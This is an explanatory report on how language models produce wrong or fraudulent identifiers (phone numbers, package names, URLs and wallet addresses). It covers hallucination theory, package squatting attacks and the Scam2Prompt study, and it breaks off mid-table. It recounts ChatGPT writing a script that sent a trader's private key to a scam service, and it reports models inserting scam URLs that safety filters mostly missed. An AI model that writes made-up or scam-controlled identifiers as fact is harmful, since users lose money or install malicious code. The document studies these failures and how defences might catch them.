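# Package names, links, phone numbers and wallet addresses that AI models cannot verify

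## What an identifier tells you and what it leaves out

People ask AI chatbots for phone numbers, web addresses, names of software packages and accounts to send money to. Each of these is an identifier, a short string of characters that is useful only because it leads somewhere. AI models get some identifiers wrong, make others up, and repeat some that fraudsters have planted. The user often cannot tell, because the characters do not show who controls the phone number, website, package or account.

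A customer who has lost a bank card might ask a chatbot for the bank's support number and get back ten digits in the usual format. The number may still belong to the bank. If the bank has given it up, it may now be unused, or belong to a stranger, or belong to someone who will answer in the bank's name and ask for the card details. The chatbot's reply would look the same in every case. The customer also can't tell whether the chatbot copied the digits from the bank's own page or generated them the way it generates the rest of the sentence.

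Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and write an answer by making such predictions repeatedly. A hallucination is output that reads like fact but has no basis in fact. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a study of software packages, applies the word to references to packages that do not exist. That is too narrow for phone numbers, since an invented number may well belong to someone else. So a hallucinated identifier is one that, when the model produced it, did not exist or did not belong to the intended party.

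### Four questions

An opaque identifier is a string that points to a resource or a person but whose text does not prove who controls it. To resolve it is to look it up and reach whatever it currently points to, for instance by dialing the number or downloading the package. Four separate questions apply to any such string:

1. Is it well formed, meaning that it fits the pattern for its kind?
2. Does it exist, meaning that it resolves to something?
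3. Who controls it?
4. Is it safe to use now?

It is tempting to treat these as one question, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

A correct format is very weak evidence that an identifier is real. NANPA, which administers the numbering plan that the United States shares with Canada and 18 other countries, gives the pattern for a phone number as ten digits, with the first and fourth from 2 to 9 and the rest unrestricted. That pattern allows 6.4 billion strings. NPAC, which tracks US numbers as they move between phone companies, counts nearly 1 billion US telephone numbers in *Access U.S. number portability data from the only authorized source*, so even allowing for the other countries' numbers, a string can fit the pattern and reach no one.

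The rules of PyPI, the main public collection of packages for the programming language Python, provide a harmless example of the gap between existence and control. (A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a programmer installs by name.) Suppose one developer runs a project on their own website, and another developer, with no bad intent, uploads an unrelated package to PyPI under the same name. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, the first developer cannot claim the name, even if the outside project becomes well known and the package never does. Someone who reads about the project and then looks for it on PyPI will find the unrelated package, which installs without an error.

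Knowing who owns a website does not establish that it is safe either. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts real malicious websites into seven categories, one of which is normal websites that had been hacked. The address and owner of such a site are correct, but the page is still dangerous.

The answers also go out of date. The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, estimated in *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2018) that subscribers gave up about 35 million numbers a year, which then became available to new customers. The FCC's final rule of the same title (2019) set the minimum wait before reassignment at 45 days. A clinic's number on an old web page or in a model's training text can therefore belong to a stranger within two months of the clinic giving it up.

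### How each kind of identifier gets its owner

The four kinds of identifier differ a good deal in who hands them out and in how much an outsider can learn.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | What it resolves to | Who may claim one | Can the public look up the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package name (PyPI, npm) | The registry, to whoever uploads first | The files under that name | Anyone with an email address | Only an account name that the user chose |
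| Domain name | A registry, through a registrar or reseller | A server | Almost anyone, for most endings | Usually not; dates and registrar are public |
| Phone number (North America) | A phone company, from a block it holds | The line that the company connects | Any customer | No |
| Wallet address | Nobody; the owner's software computes it | An account on a public ledger | Anyone | No; payments are public, names are not |

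A registry records which names people have taken and who took them. PyPI is the registry for Python packages, and npm is the one for JavaScript. By Churilov's count, PyPI held about 857,000 names in July 2026 and npm held about 4.2 million. Neither reviews a package's first upload. PyPI blocks some names in advance and removes malware and empty placeholder packages after upload. npm's *Dispute Resolution* page forbids taking a name just to hold it, but npm does not search for violations, and it warns that a name being in use does not mean npm considers it valid.

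Some package names include a hint about who owns them. npm gives every organization a scope, which is a prefix that only that organization can publish under. An organization called "wombat", for example, gets @wombat. This helps only programmers who already know that the scope belongs to the company.

A person or organization registers a domain name, such as example.com, through a company called a registrar or through a reseller, according to ICANN (2023), the body that coordinates the domain system. Public lookups once commonly returned the owner's name and address. ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026), which covers generic endings such as .com, now requires registrars to publish the creation date, the registrar's name and a contact for reporting abuse. Registrars must hide the holder's name, street and phone number where privacy law requires it, and they may hide them elsewhere. They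 can also replace the holder's email address with a web form, which must not reveal who will read the message. *Domain privacy after GDPR*, a help page from the registrar DNSimple, describes this redaction as the default for most generic endings. An outsider can usually learn that a domain is three weeks old, but not who holds it.

Phone number records are even less open to the public. NANPA assigns blocks of numbers to phone companies, which give individual numbers to customers. NANPA's *Instructions for Law Enforcement for identifying a Service Provider (Carrier)* (2025) shows how little anyone outside the company can see. A police officer with a suspicious number first calls an automated service to learn whether the number has moved between companies. If it has not, the officer turns to NANPA, which has no information on the ten-digit number and can only show which company holds the block.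 The officer must then find that company's contact for subpoenas. A bank customer has none of these routes, and the database of moved numbers is open only to qualified organizations for specific uses.

Any person or company can get a toll-free number, generally first come, first served, according to *How can I Get a Toll Free Number*, a page by Somos, the firm that runs the US toll-free database. These numbers are therefore less official than they look.

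A wallet address names an account on the shared ledger of a cryptocurrency, and it has no registry behind it at all. In Bitcoin and Ethereum, the user's software picks a long random number as a secret key and computes the address from it. Whoever has the key can spend the money. There is no application and no fee, and the software can do all this without an internet connection. Anyone can read the ledger and see what went in and out of an address, but the ledger holds no names. Existence means little here, because the network will accept a payment to a well-formed address whether or not a living person has the key, and no bank stands in between to reverse it. (Many address formats include a checksum, which catches typing slips and has no bearing on ownership.)

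### Which part of a web address shows control

Web addresses, or URLs, deserve a closer look because one part of them does carry information about control, and most of the rest is free text. Here is an address on example.com, a domain that standards bodies set aside for use in examples:

`https://help.example.com/cards/lost?lang=en`

The opening "https" is the scheme, which specifies the method of delivery. "help" is a subdomain, "/cards/lost" is the path to a page, and "lang=en" is a parameter that the browser passes to the site. The registrable domain, example.com, is the part that matters, and somebody had to register it. Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display*, written for browser developers, identifies it as the part users normally care about when deciding whether to trust a page. The site's owner can put any words in the subdomain, path and parameters, including a bank's name. Kong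 and colleagues base their threat model on this, with an attacker who already has a malicious site rewriting those three parts to make the link look respectable.

A link's hostname is the text between the double slash and the next slash, excluding anything up to an @ sign and any colon and number at the end. The hostname ends in a public suffix, under which unrelated people can register names. The registrable domain is that suffix plus the one label to its left. In www.example.com, the suffix is "com", so the registrable domain is example.com. In bbc.co.uk, the suffix is "co.uk", so the registrable domain has three labels.

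A program can't calculate where the suffix stops, so it needs a list. Mozilla volunteers maintain one by hand, the Public Suffix List, with submissions from registries. The URL standard by WHATWG, a web standards group, gives the example of whatwg.github.io, where the suffix is all of "github.io". GitHub, a company that hosts code, lets its users publish pages there, so the page belongs to the user even though the company's name is in the address. WHATWG also warns against treating the registrable domain as a hard security boundary, since different programs carry different versions of the list.

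If the scheme is plain "http", the domain doesn't reliably show where the content came from, because someone on the network between the user and the site can alter the page. A more basic limit is that a reader who correctly identifies the domain in a URL still has to know whether the bank uses that domain. According to Chromium's guide, the web's security model relies on users to recognize which names belong to legitimate organizations, but a customer who asks a chatbot for the bank's website is asking because they don't know.

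### Squatting before language models

People exploited wrong names long before chatbots existed. Squatting means registering a name expecting others to reach it by mistake, and it has two established forms in software packages.

In typosquatting, an attacker registers misspellings of popular package names. A misspelled name normally produces an error, which the programmer corrects, but once the attacker has registered the misspelling, the same typo installs the attacker's code. SLSA (2024), a project that writes security standards for software supply chains, points out that because the genuine package is public, the attacker can publish a faithful copy of it, let people build on it, and add the malware in a later update. A programmer who tested the package before that update would have found nothing wrong.

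Dependency confusion can happen even when the package name is typed correctly. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry and set their tools to check it before the public one. A machine with the wrong settings may look in the public registry for a package that only the company should have. Normally no package by that name exists there, and the build fails. But if an outsider has learned the internal name and registered it publicly, the machine downloads the outsider's package. Alex Birsan made the method widely known in 2021, after using it on Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

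Both attacks work because many package managers, the programs that fetch and install packages, identify a package by its name alone. The victim's only protection was an error message, which anyone could remove by registering the missing name. Companies can deal with dependency confusion by specifying in advance where each internal package must come from. Typosquatting is harder to deal with because, according to SLSA, a tool cannot determine which package the programmer meant. It can only display details about the package it found, and those details may describe the impostor. Slopsquatting, the registration of package names that language models invent, presents the same difficulty, except that the mistaken name comes from a model. *ConfuGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting deceptive package names, lists domain names and blockchain names among the other targets of naming confusion.

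### Safety training, guardrails and agents

Developers have two main ways to keep a language model's output from causing harm. Safety training teaches the model to avoid harmful answers, typically by rewarding good responses and penalizing bad ones. One result is that the model refuses some requests. A guardrail is a separate filter, often a smaller model, that classifies the main model's input or output as safe or unsafe. Kong and colleagues built one that inspects web addresses (URLs) and decides whether to pass each one on.

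An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by installing software or opening web pages. Kong and colleagues describe a web agent that first decides whether to accept a URL and then calls a tool to visit the page and read it. The bank customer had to make the call themselves and might have compared the number with the one on an old statement, but an agent can write a package name and install the package in the same run, before anyone looks at the name.

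## How a language model comes to write an identifier

When a chatbot answers the bank customer without looking up the phone number, whether the digits are right depends mostly on what the model's training text contained.

### From the request to the string

Software first splits the customer's request into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The model processes these tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word, which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

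The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a fairly likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Writing a phone number takes several of these rounds. Each round depends on the digits already written, but none checks the number against a record of who holds it.

Models can plan ahead within this process. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it often had candidate rhymes active before it began a line of verse. Planning works for a poem because many endings would be acceptable, but it can't supply the last four digits of a support number that the model never learned.

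If the training text repeated a phone number often enough, the model can recall it, reproducing the string token by token. Otherwise it can still compose a number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The model uses the same process for both, and the output doesn't show whether a number was recalled or composed. The model can also combine the two, recalling an area code and composing the digits after it.

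How believable a composed string is depends on the kind of identifier. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish facts that follow rules from arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out without having seen them. Most identifiers contain both. The length of a phone number follows a rule, while most of its digits are close to arbitrary. Package names consist largely of ordinary words, so a model can compose one that looks very natural. People who want a coding project usually give only its name and leave the model to fill in the owner's account. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that the account name often bears no relation to the project's name.

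A language model can compose a birthday the same way it composes an identifier, since both have a fixed format and arbitrary content. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn, but someone who saw only one of the answers would have had no reason to doubt it.

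### Why one wrong character matters

Ordinary prose doesn't have to be exact. "Call the support line" and "ring the helpline" work equally well, and readers still understand "suport". But an identifier has no synonyms, and one that is almost right is usually as bad as a random guess. If the last digit of a bank's phone number is wrong, the call reaches another subscriber or nobody.

Small error rates also add up over the length of a string. If a model got each character right 99% of the time and errors were independent, it would get a ten-digit phone number entirely right about 90% of the time, and the 40 variable characters of an Ethereum wallet address about 67% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a model that has memorized a string tends to get all of it right. A paragraph with one slightly odd word in a hundred would still pass as good writing, and standard next-token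 training has no extra penalty for an error in a phone number.

### The theory of arbitrary facts

Kalai and colleagues (2025) explain in two parts why a model generates a made-up number instead of "I don't know". The first part covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, and the second covers the training and testing that follow.

For pretraining, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares writing a valid answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can act as a judge by counting an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The paper proves that the model's rate of wrong answers is at least roughly twice its error rate as a judge on a test made up of half valid answers and half random wrong ones. A good model judges spelling well because spelling has patterns, but birthdays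 follow no pattern, so no judge can beat chance on a birthday missing from the training text.

The paper makes this exact for what it calls the Arbitrary Facts model. Each question has one right answer, which chance picks uniformly from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. There is only one way to write it. "I don't know" always counts as valid. The training text contains no errors, and users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text does. Under these assumptions, for any learning method at all, the following holds with probability of at least 99%:

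`err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ`

- **err** is the share of the model's responses that are wrong.
- **sr**, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N.
- **min|E|** is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For a birthday it is 364.
- **N** is the number of training examples.
- **δ** measures miscalibration at one threshold. It is the gap between the share of the model's own answers to which it gives a probability above 1/min|E| and the share of training answers to which it does so.

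Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model toward such improvements.

An invented training set contains 100 million statements, each giving one company's support number. Twenty million companies appear once each, and two million better-known companies appear 40 times each. The singleton rate is therefore 20 million divided by 100 million, or 0.2. With about 6.4 billion well-formed numbers, the second term is almost zero. The third is (35 + 6 × 18.4) / 10,000, or about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a wrong number at least 18.5% of the time. The theorem also shows that some calibrated method would be wrong at most about 20.1% of the time here, so the lower bound is tight. With only 10,000 statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would be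 0.9, and the lower bound would be useless.

The unavoidable errors concern companies whose numbers never appeared in the training set. A model could memorize all 22 million numbers that did appear, including the 20 million that appeared only once. The singleton rate, which is the share of items seen exactly once, matters because in a random sample it is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. This estimator is due to Alan Turing. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), relies on the fact that training cannot depend on an answer it never included. That answer can therefore be treated as if it were picked at random after training finished, so no method can favor it in advance.

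Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that hallucination started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the set, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Both results fit the formula, in which greater miscalibration (δ) permits fewer errors.

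Real support numbers violate several of the assumptions. They cluster by area code, a bank may have a dozen valid ones, and people write them in different formats. Web pages also contain outdated and sometimes fraudulent numbers, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors in training text to raise the rate above their bound. The bound's inputs cannot be measured directly from a commercial model. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on the earlier Kalai–Vempala theory, notes that both the unseen share of facts and the miscalibration must be estimated indirectly.

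A major bank's phone number appears on thousands of pages, so the singleton rate for such numbers is close to zero and the bound is uninformative, but a model may still get the number wrong. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), concedes that models have often invented references, even though authors and journals list published articles in many places, so their singleton rate should be low. The paper attributes this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. The same could easily be true of phone numbers.

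### Why a model guesses instead of abstaining

The bound covers only pretrained models. Developers then train these models further, partly to make them admit ignorance. A model that abstained on every unknown number would make no errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that testing discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

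Suppose a model has a one in 100 chance of producing the right support number. Under the usual scoring, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, so guessing earns 0.01 points on average and the model should guess. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target in the question. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess averages about −8.9 points and the model should abstain. Web search alone does not remove the incentive to guess, because under the usual scoring a guess still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

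The *Nature* version includes an experiment with four leading models from late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but also right answers. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When a point was deducted for each wrong answer, Gemini scored higher with the method (0.52) than without it (0.43).

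OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) offers experiments to complement the theory. It points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. The distinction matters for phone numbers because better scoring could make a model more willing to admit that it doesn't know a number, but would not supply the number. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that abstaining helps, but holds that the underlying fault is the model's incomplete picture of the world, and that a model may misinterpret even a perfectly retrieved fact.

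*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further and argues that incentives cannot fix the problem. It claims that a language model has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing, and that "I don't know" is just a learned phrase the model produces when a question resembles earlier ones that received that reply. If so, rewarding abstention would teach a model to abstain only on questions that look familiar. Researchers can test this claim by looking inside models, and the results so far count against its strong form.

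### How a model registers a familiar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that track whether a model recognizes a name as one it can recall facts about. By strengthening different signals, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about people it recognized, or invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the signals using a pretrained model, and the same signals controlled refusals in its chat version, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

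Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its parts. Their method breaks the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something a person can usually name, such as a city or a request for help. One group of features promotes replies like "I can't answer that". This group appears to be active by default when a user asks the chatbot something, and features for known people and known answers suppress it.

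The model did not recognize the name Michael Batkin, so when the researchers asked which sport he plays, its default refusal stayed on and it apologized. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the known-name features switched off the refusal and the model answered. The researchers then turned up the known-answer features during the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport. Given an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport without the chat format, the model had continued it with "pickleball."

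The model also made a mistake without any interference, and this one is more relevant to identifiers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. In the Karpathy case, several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and the model refused when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Recognizing the name seems to have helped switch off the default refusal, even though the model lacked the requested fact.

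Similarly, a model that has read a lot about a retailer, but never its support number, might recognize the name, drop its default caution and make up a number. This is an inference from the Karpathy case. Lindsey and colleagues did not test phone numbers or companies' contact details, and a model might have learned to be more cautious about these than about paper titles. If the inference is right, the risk would be greatest for companies with familiar names and rarely printed numbers. Users would be misled if they took the model's fluency about the company as a sign that the number was correct.

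The evidence for this mechanism has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They had to push features far beyond their normal levels to change the model's answers. Turning up the unknown-name features also did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, so the circuit they drew is only part of the explanation.

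Models also differ greatly in how well they handle unfamiliar names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up names of bacterial species and allowed them to answer "NA". Across all models, a third of the responses treated a nonexistent species as real. The rate was 0.5% for gpt-5-nano, a small model, and 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. So some models can recognize an unknown name very reliably. But a made-up species is an easier case than a real company whose phone number the model never learned, because nothing about the species is familiar.

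### Copying a string that is already in view

A model often has to copy an identifier exactly rather than remember it, because the user has pasted it in or a search has returned the page that contains it. Two 2026 studies of this kind of copying have apparently opposite results.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long lists of measurements and strings made of two symbols. All three often failed, and accuracy on the longer inputs often fell well below 50%. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models copy random text almost flawlessly.

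Repetition explains the difference. Wen and colleagues chose strings full of repeated stretches, and when they varied the amount of repetition in one test, keeping the length at 1,000, accuracy fell as repetition rose. Guo and colleagues also found failures when their strings contained long runs of one letter, which models continued for too long or cut short.

Both groups offer a similar explanation. A model can copy by position, which requires keeping track of how far along the string it is. It can also copy by context, finding the last few characters it wrote in the original and writing whatever follows them there. Context works well in a random string, where a short stretch seldom occurs twice, but not in a run of 500 identical letters, where every place looks the same. Wen and colleagues conclude, from the attention patterns of a small model they trained, that models mix the two methods.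 The fault does not seem inherent in the basic design, since each group proved that a two-layer network of the same general type can copy such strings correctly up to a chosen length.

Most identifiers are short and contain little repetition. A North American phone number has ten digits and an Ethereum address has 42 characters, while the binary strings in Wen and colleagues' tests ran from 128 symbols to about 4,000. Neither study tested identifiers as such, but their results suggest that a current model will usually copy a phone number or wallet address correctly from a page it has been given. If the result is wrong, it is more likely that the page was wrong or that the model answered from memory.

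### Whether confidence tracks correctness

A model's confidence is of limited help to a user trying to spot composed identifiers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Even the pretrained result may not carry over to identifiers, because picking one of four options is very different from producing ten digits. A chatbot's user also does not normally see these probabilities.

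The *Nature* experiment was closer to what users encounter. The researchers told the four models how much credit they would get for abstaining and let them decide whether to answer. All four abstained more as that credit rose, but not nearly enough. When abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, every model working without the two-answer check would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. Those levels of credit create the same incentives as penalties of three and nine points for a wrong answer, when a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none.

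The experiment used general factual questions and inferred confidence from the choice to answer, not from a stated percentage. It did not measure phone numbers, web addresses or package names separately. Better calibration to the training text would also not help with a reassigned phone number, because a model may have memorized the number perfectly.

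## Why safety training and content filters miss a bad link

A language model can reproduce a fraudster's web address perfectly, either from its training text or from a page it has just read. Safety training and guardrails are meant to stop harmful output, but there is a simple argument that they will usually miss output of this kind:

1. Safeguards learn from examples labeled by meaning, such as threats, fraud or instructions for making weapons.
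2. The user's request is harmless.
3. The answer reads as harmless.
4. Whether the answer does harm depends on who controls one string in it.
5. So the safeguard has little to detect.

None of the four premises holds without exception, and the exceptions are where existing safeguards can still help.

### What safeguards learn from

Llama Guard is Meta's family of guardrail models. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) notes that such models do not explicitly address supply-chain risks. These risks reach a program through the outside components it relies on, including any web address in a script. Filters use categories that a person could apply just by reading, such as violence, harassment or malware.

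Tests of safety training have a similar slant. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public sets of prompts for testing whether coding models refuse to write malicious software. Such prompts mostly state a malicious purpose openly. The review also cites Young and Moody's unpublished test of 13 coding models. The models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful but were less likely to refuse matching requests for working code, and the gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. If caution transfers this unevenly from explanations to code when the purpose is obvious, it probably transfers even less to a bad address in an innocent script.

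Filters have a similar problem with misinformation. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested several guard models on 669,280 prompts that asked for text based on false claims. Newer models flagged more than older ones but still missed a large share, and many prompts did not fit any of the filters' harm categories. Bad links are harder to catch than false claims, which a filter could recognize from their wording if it knew the facts, because a web address doesn't show who owns it.

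Developers could label training examples by the addresses they contain instead of by what the text means. Kong and colleagues, who attribute models' failures to a lack of knowledge about malicious URLs, trained their URL filter this way. But a filter can't have learned about a domain registered after its training ended.

### The $2,500 script

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a particular token. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation, based on the chat log the trader published. ChatGPT first wrote a script for the wrong blockchain, Ethereum. When the trader asked for Solana instead, it wrote a general script with a legitimate Solana library. The trader then said the script had to buy from pump.fun, a popular trading site.

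Pump.fun had no official API (an interface that lets other people's programs use a service) for trading. The script ChatGPT wrote for a trader used a scam service's API instead, and it sent the private key of the trader's wallet to the scammers. The script had errors, so the trader debugged it with ChatGPT several times before it ran. Within 30 minutes of the successful run, the wallet's contents, worth about $2,500, were gone.

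This case fits the argument only in part. The request was ordinary, and nothing in the address proved that a criminal ran the service. But the code itself contained a warning sign, because it sent the wallet's private key to the service. A legitimate service never asks for that key, which is all a thief needs to take the funds. Instead, the user's own computer signs each transaction and sends only the signature. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the case, points out that the code labeled the data it was about to send, with the private key right below the label.

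A filter could therefore have blocked the script with a rule against sending private keys to any server, whoever owned it. A similar rule would not help with a script that sends an order and a payment to a fake shop, because a script for a real shop would do the same.

Chen and colleagues present the case as an example of scam content absorbed from training data. However, according to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, a screenshot of the chat shows a list of sources, which suggests that ChatGPT found the service through web search. The founder of the security firm SlowMist, quoted in the same article, said that the scammers had registered the domain only two months earlier. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, according to Chen and colleagues' table, about a year before the domain was registered. If the trader was using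 GPT-4o, the model cannot have learned the address in training, and cleaner training data would not have prevented the loss.

The scammers had prepared for both routes. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) describes how they promoted the fake API through blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories. Some of the accounts they used had biographies, profile pictures and believable coding histories. Netcraft, the security company Rashid works for, found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. Those copies may end up in later models' training data.

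### How Scam2Prompt measured the problem

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the trader's loss was an isolated case. They started with two public databases of scam sites, one with 187,555 entries from the wallet maker MetaMask and one with 119,828 from the security firm PhishFort. Many of the sites were offline or unsuitable for simple text extraction, which left 28,570 usable pages. Three language models then wrote 265,114 short programming requests based on the text of these pages.

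Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) then answered the requests with code, without web search. The researchers extracted every URL from the code and checked it with three detection services (ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup). They counted a program as malicious if at least one service flagged a URL in it.

The models wrote about 1.06 million programs. The share of programs that were malicious averaged 4.24% and ranged from 3.19% to 5.94% across the 12 pairings of a model that wrote requests with a model that wrote code. The risk per URL was higher because many programs contained no URL. In a repeat run with more random sampling, GPT-4o wrote 39,222 URLs in answer to its own 100,712 requests, and the detectors flagged 11.9% of those URLs.

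The researchers then built a harder test, Innoc2Scam-bench, from the 3,150 requests to which all four models had responded with a malicious program. Of these, 1,991 contained a known scam URL or domain. The researchers kept a random 400 of those and all 1,159 others. Three researchers reviewed each request and removed 182 by majority vote. Of the 1,377 that remained, 342 contained a scam URL or domain.

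Among the seven models released in 2025 that were given this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest malicious rate, at 12.9%, and DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest, at 47.3%. Changing the setup made little difference. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 50.0% and 50.3% whether it received plain instructions, instructions to break the task into steps, or instructions with worked examples. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 had rates between 34.9% and 41.6%. The smallest had the lowest rate, but it also wrote shorter programs and fewer of them contained a URL, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute its lower rate to better judgment.

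### Why neither figure is an everyday rate

The 4.24% comes from requests that were each based on a scam page and intended to lead a model to that page, so it is not the rate for all programs these models write. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues apply the figure to "sensitive topics frequently exploited by scammers". Nobody has measured what proportion of everyday coding requests resemble the ones in the study. If it were one in 1,000, and the rest never produced a scam link, the everyday rate would be about four in 100,000.

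The range of 12.9% to 47.3% is even less representative of ordinary use, because it comes from 3,150 requests that were the worst 1.2% of the original set. The paper calls the benchmark a stress test and warns against reading its results as everyday rates.

GPT-4o had originally produced a malicious program for all 1,377 requests, since that was a condition for including them. When the researchers repeated the requests about two months later, its rate was 50.04%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Selection could also explain some of the drop, because if a model's answers vary from run to run, some of the requests will have met the condition by chance.

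The detectors can flag a legitimate site that its owner has recovered from hijackers, and they can miss a new scam that nobody has reported. Many of the newly found URLs were inactive when the researchers checked them later. A script that calls an inactive URL does no immediate harm, but it is still counted as malicious.

### How harmless the requests were

The reviewers removed requests that only asked for a summary, and requests for help with manual tasks such as opening an account. Passing this review meant that a request was for code, but did not establish that its purpose was innocent. One request that passed, the paper's worked example, asked for code to use a Bitcoin mixing service. Such services obscure where coins came from, and this one advertised laundry in its page title. GPT-5 refused to write the code, while the other six models wrote it and included a malicious URL.

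The paper classifies only nine of the 1,377 requests as concerning mixers or similar privacy tools. Nearly half had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, including 113 about online retail and 28 about travel. A request for code to connect to an online shop contains very little that a filter could flag.

The filters' results mostly support the second premise. A filter from NVIDIA flagged none of the 1,377 requests, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nine, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 88, or about 6%. The 342 requests that named a scam site were worded just as ordinarily as the rest, but looking up the name would have exposed the problem before the model wrote anything.

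### What the filters caught in the code

Chen and colleagues also ran the three filters on the malicious programs that the seven models had written.

| Filter | Malicious programs flagged |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0 of 3,452 |
| NeMo Guardrails with NVIDIA's Nemotron filter | 0% to 0.7%, depending on the model that wrote the code |
| Llama Guard 3 | 291 of 3,452 (8.43%) |

The NeMo result is the most informative of the three. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's software for attaching filters to a model, and the filter here worked from a written list of unsafe categories. The researchers added a category for the use of a scam API or website, but the filter flagged only eight programs in total and classified them as criminal planning. It had a suitable category but apparently lacked information about which addresses belonged to scammers.

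Llama Guard 3 did better, but its 8.43% flag rate is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't report how often it flagged harmless programs written for the same requests. If it flagged those equally often, it was reacting to the subject matter. One result suggests that it was. When given each request together with the program, the filter flagged 517 of the 3,452 pairs, or 15%, although the programs and their URLs were unchanged.

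The researchers also considered the product Guardrails AI but decided that its checks did not fit the problem. It can detect a URL in a text and test whether the address is reachable. That test only checks that the site exists, so a working scam site passes it.

### Refusing more often and choosing better links

A model can lower its malicious rate by writing fewer bad links or by answering fewer requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's content filter refused 553 of the 1,377 requests, or 40%, and the headline figures count refusals as non-malicious, according to *Scam2Prompt*'s project page. The table's last column separates the two effects by covering only the 637 requests that all seven models completed.

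| Model | Refused | Malicious, all requests | Malicious, completed requests | Malicious, the 637 shared requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
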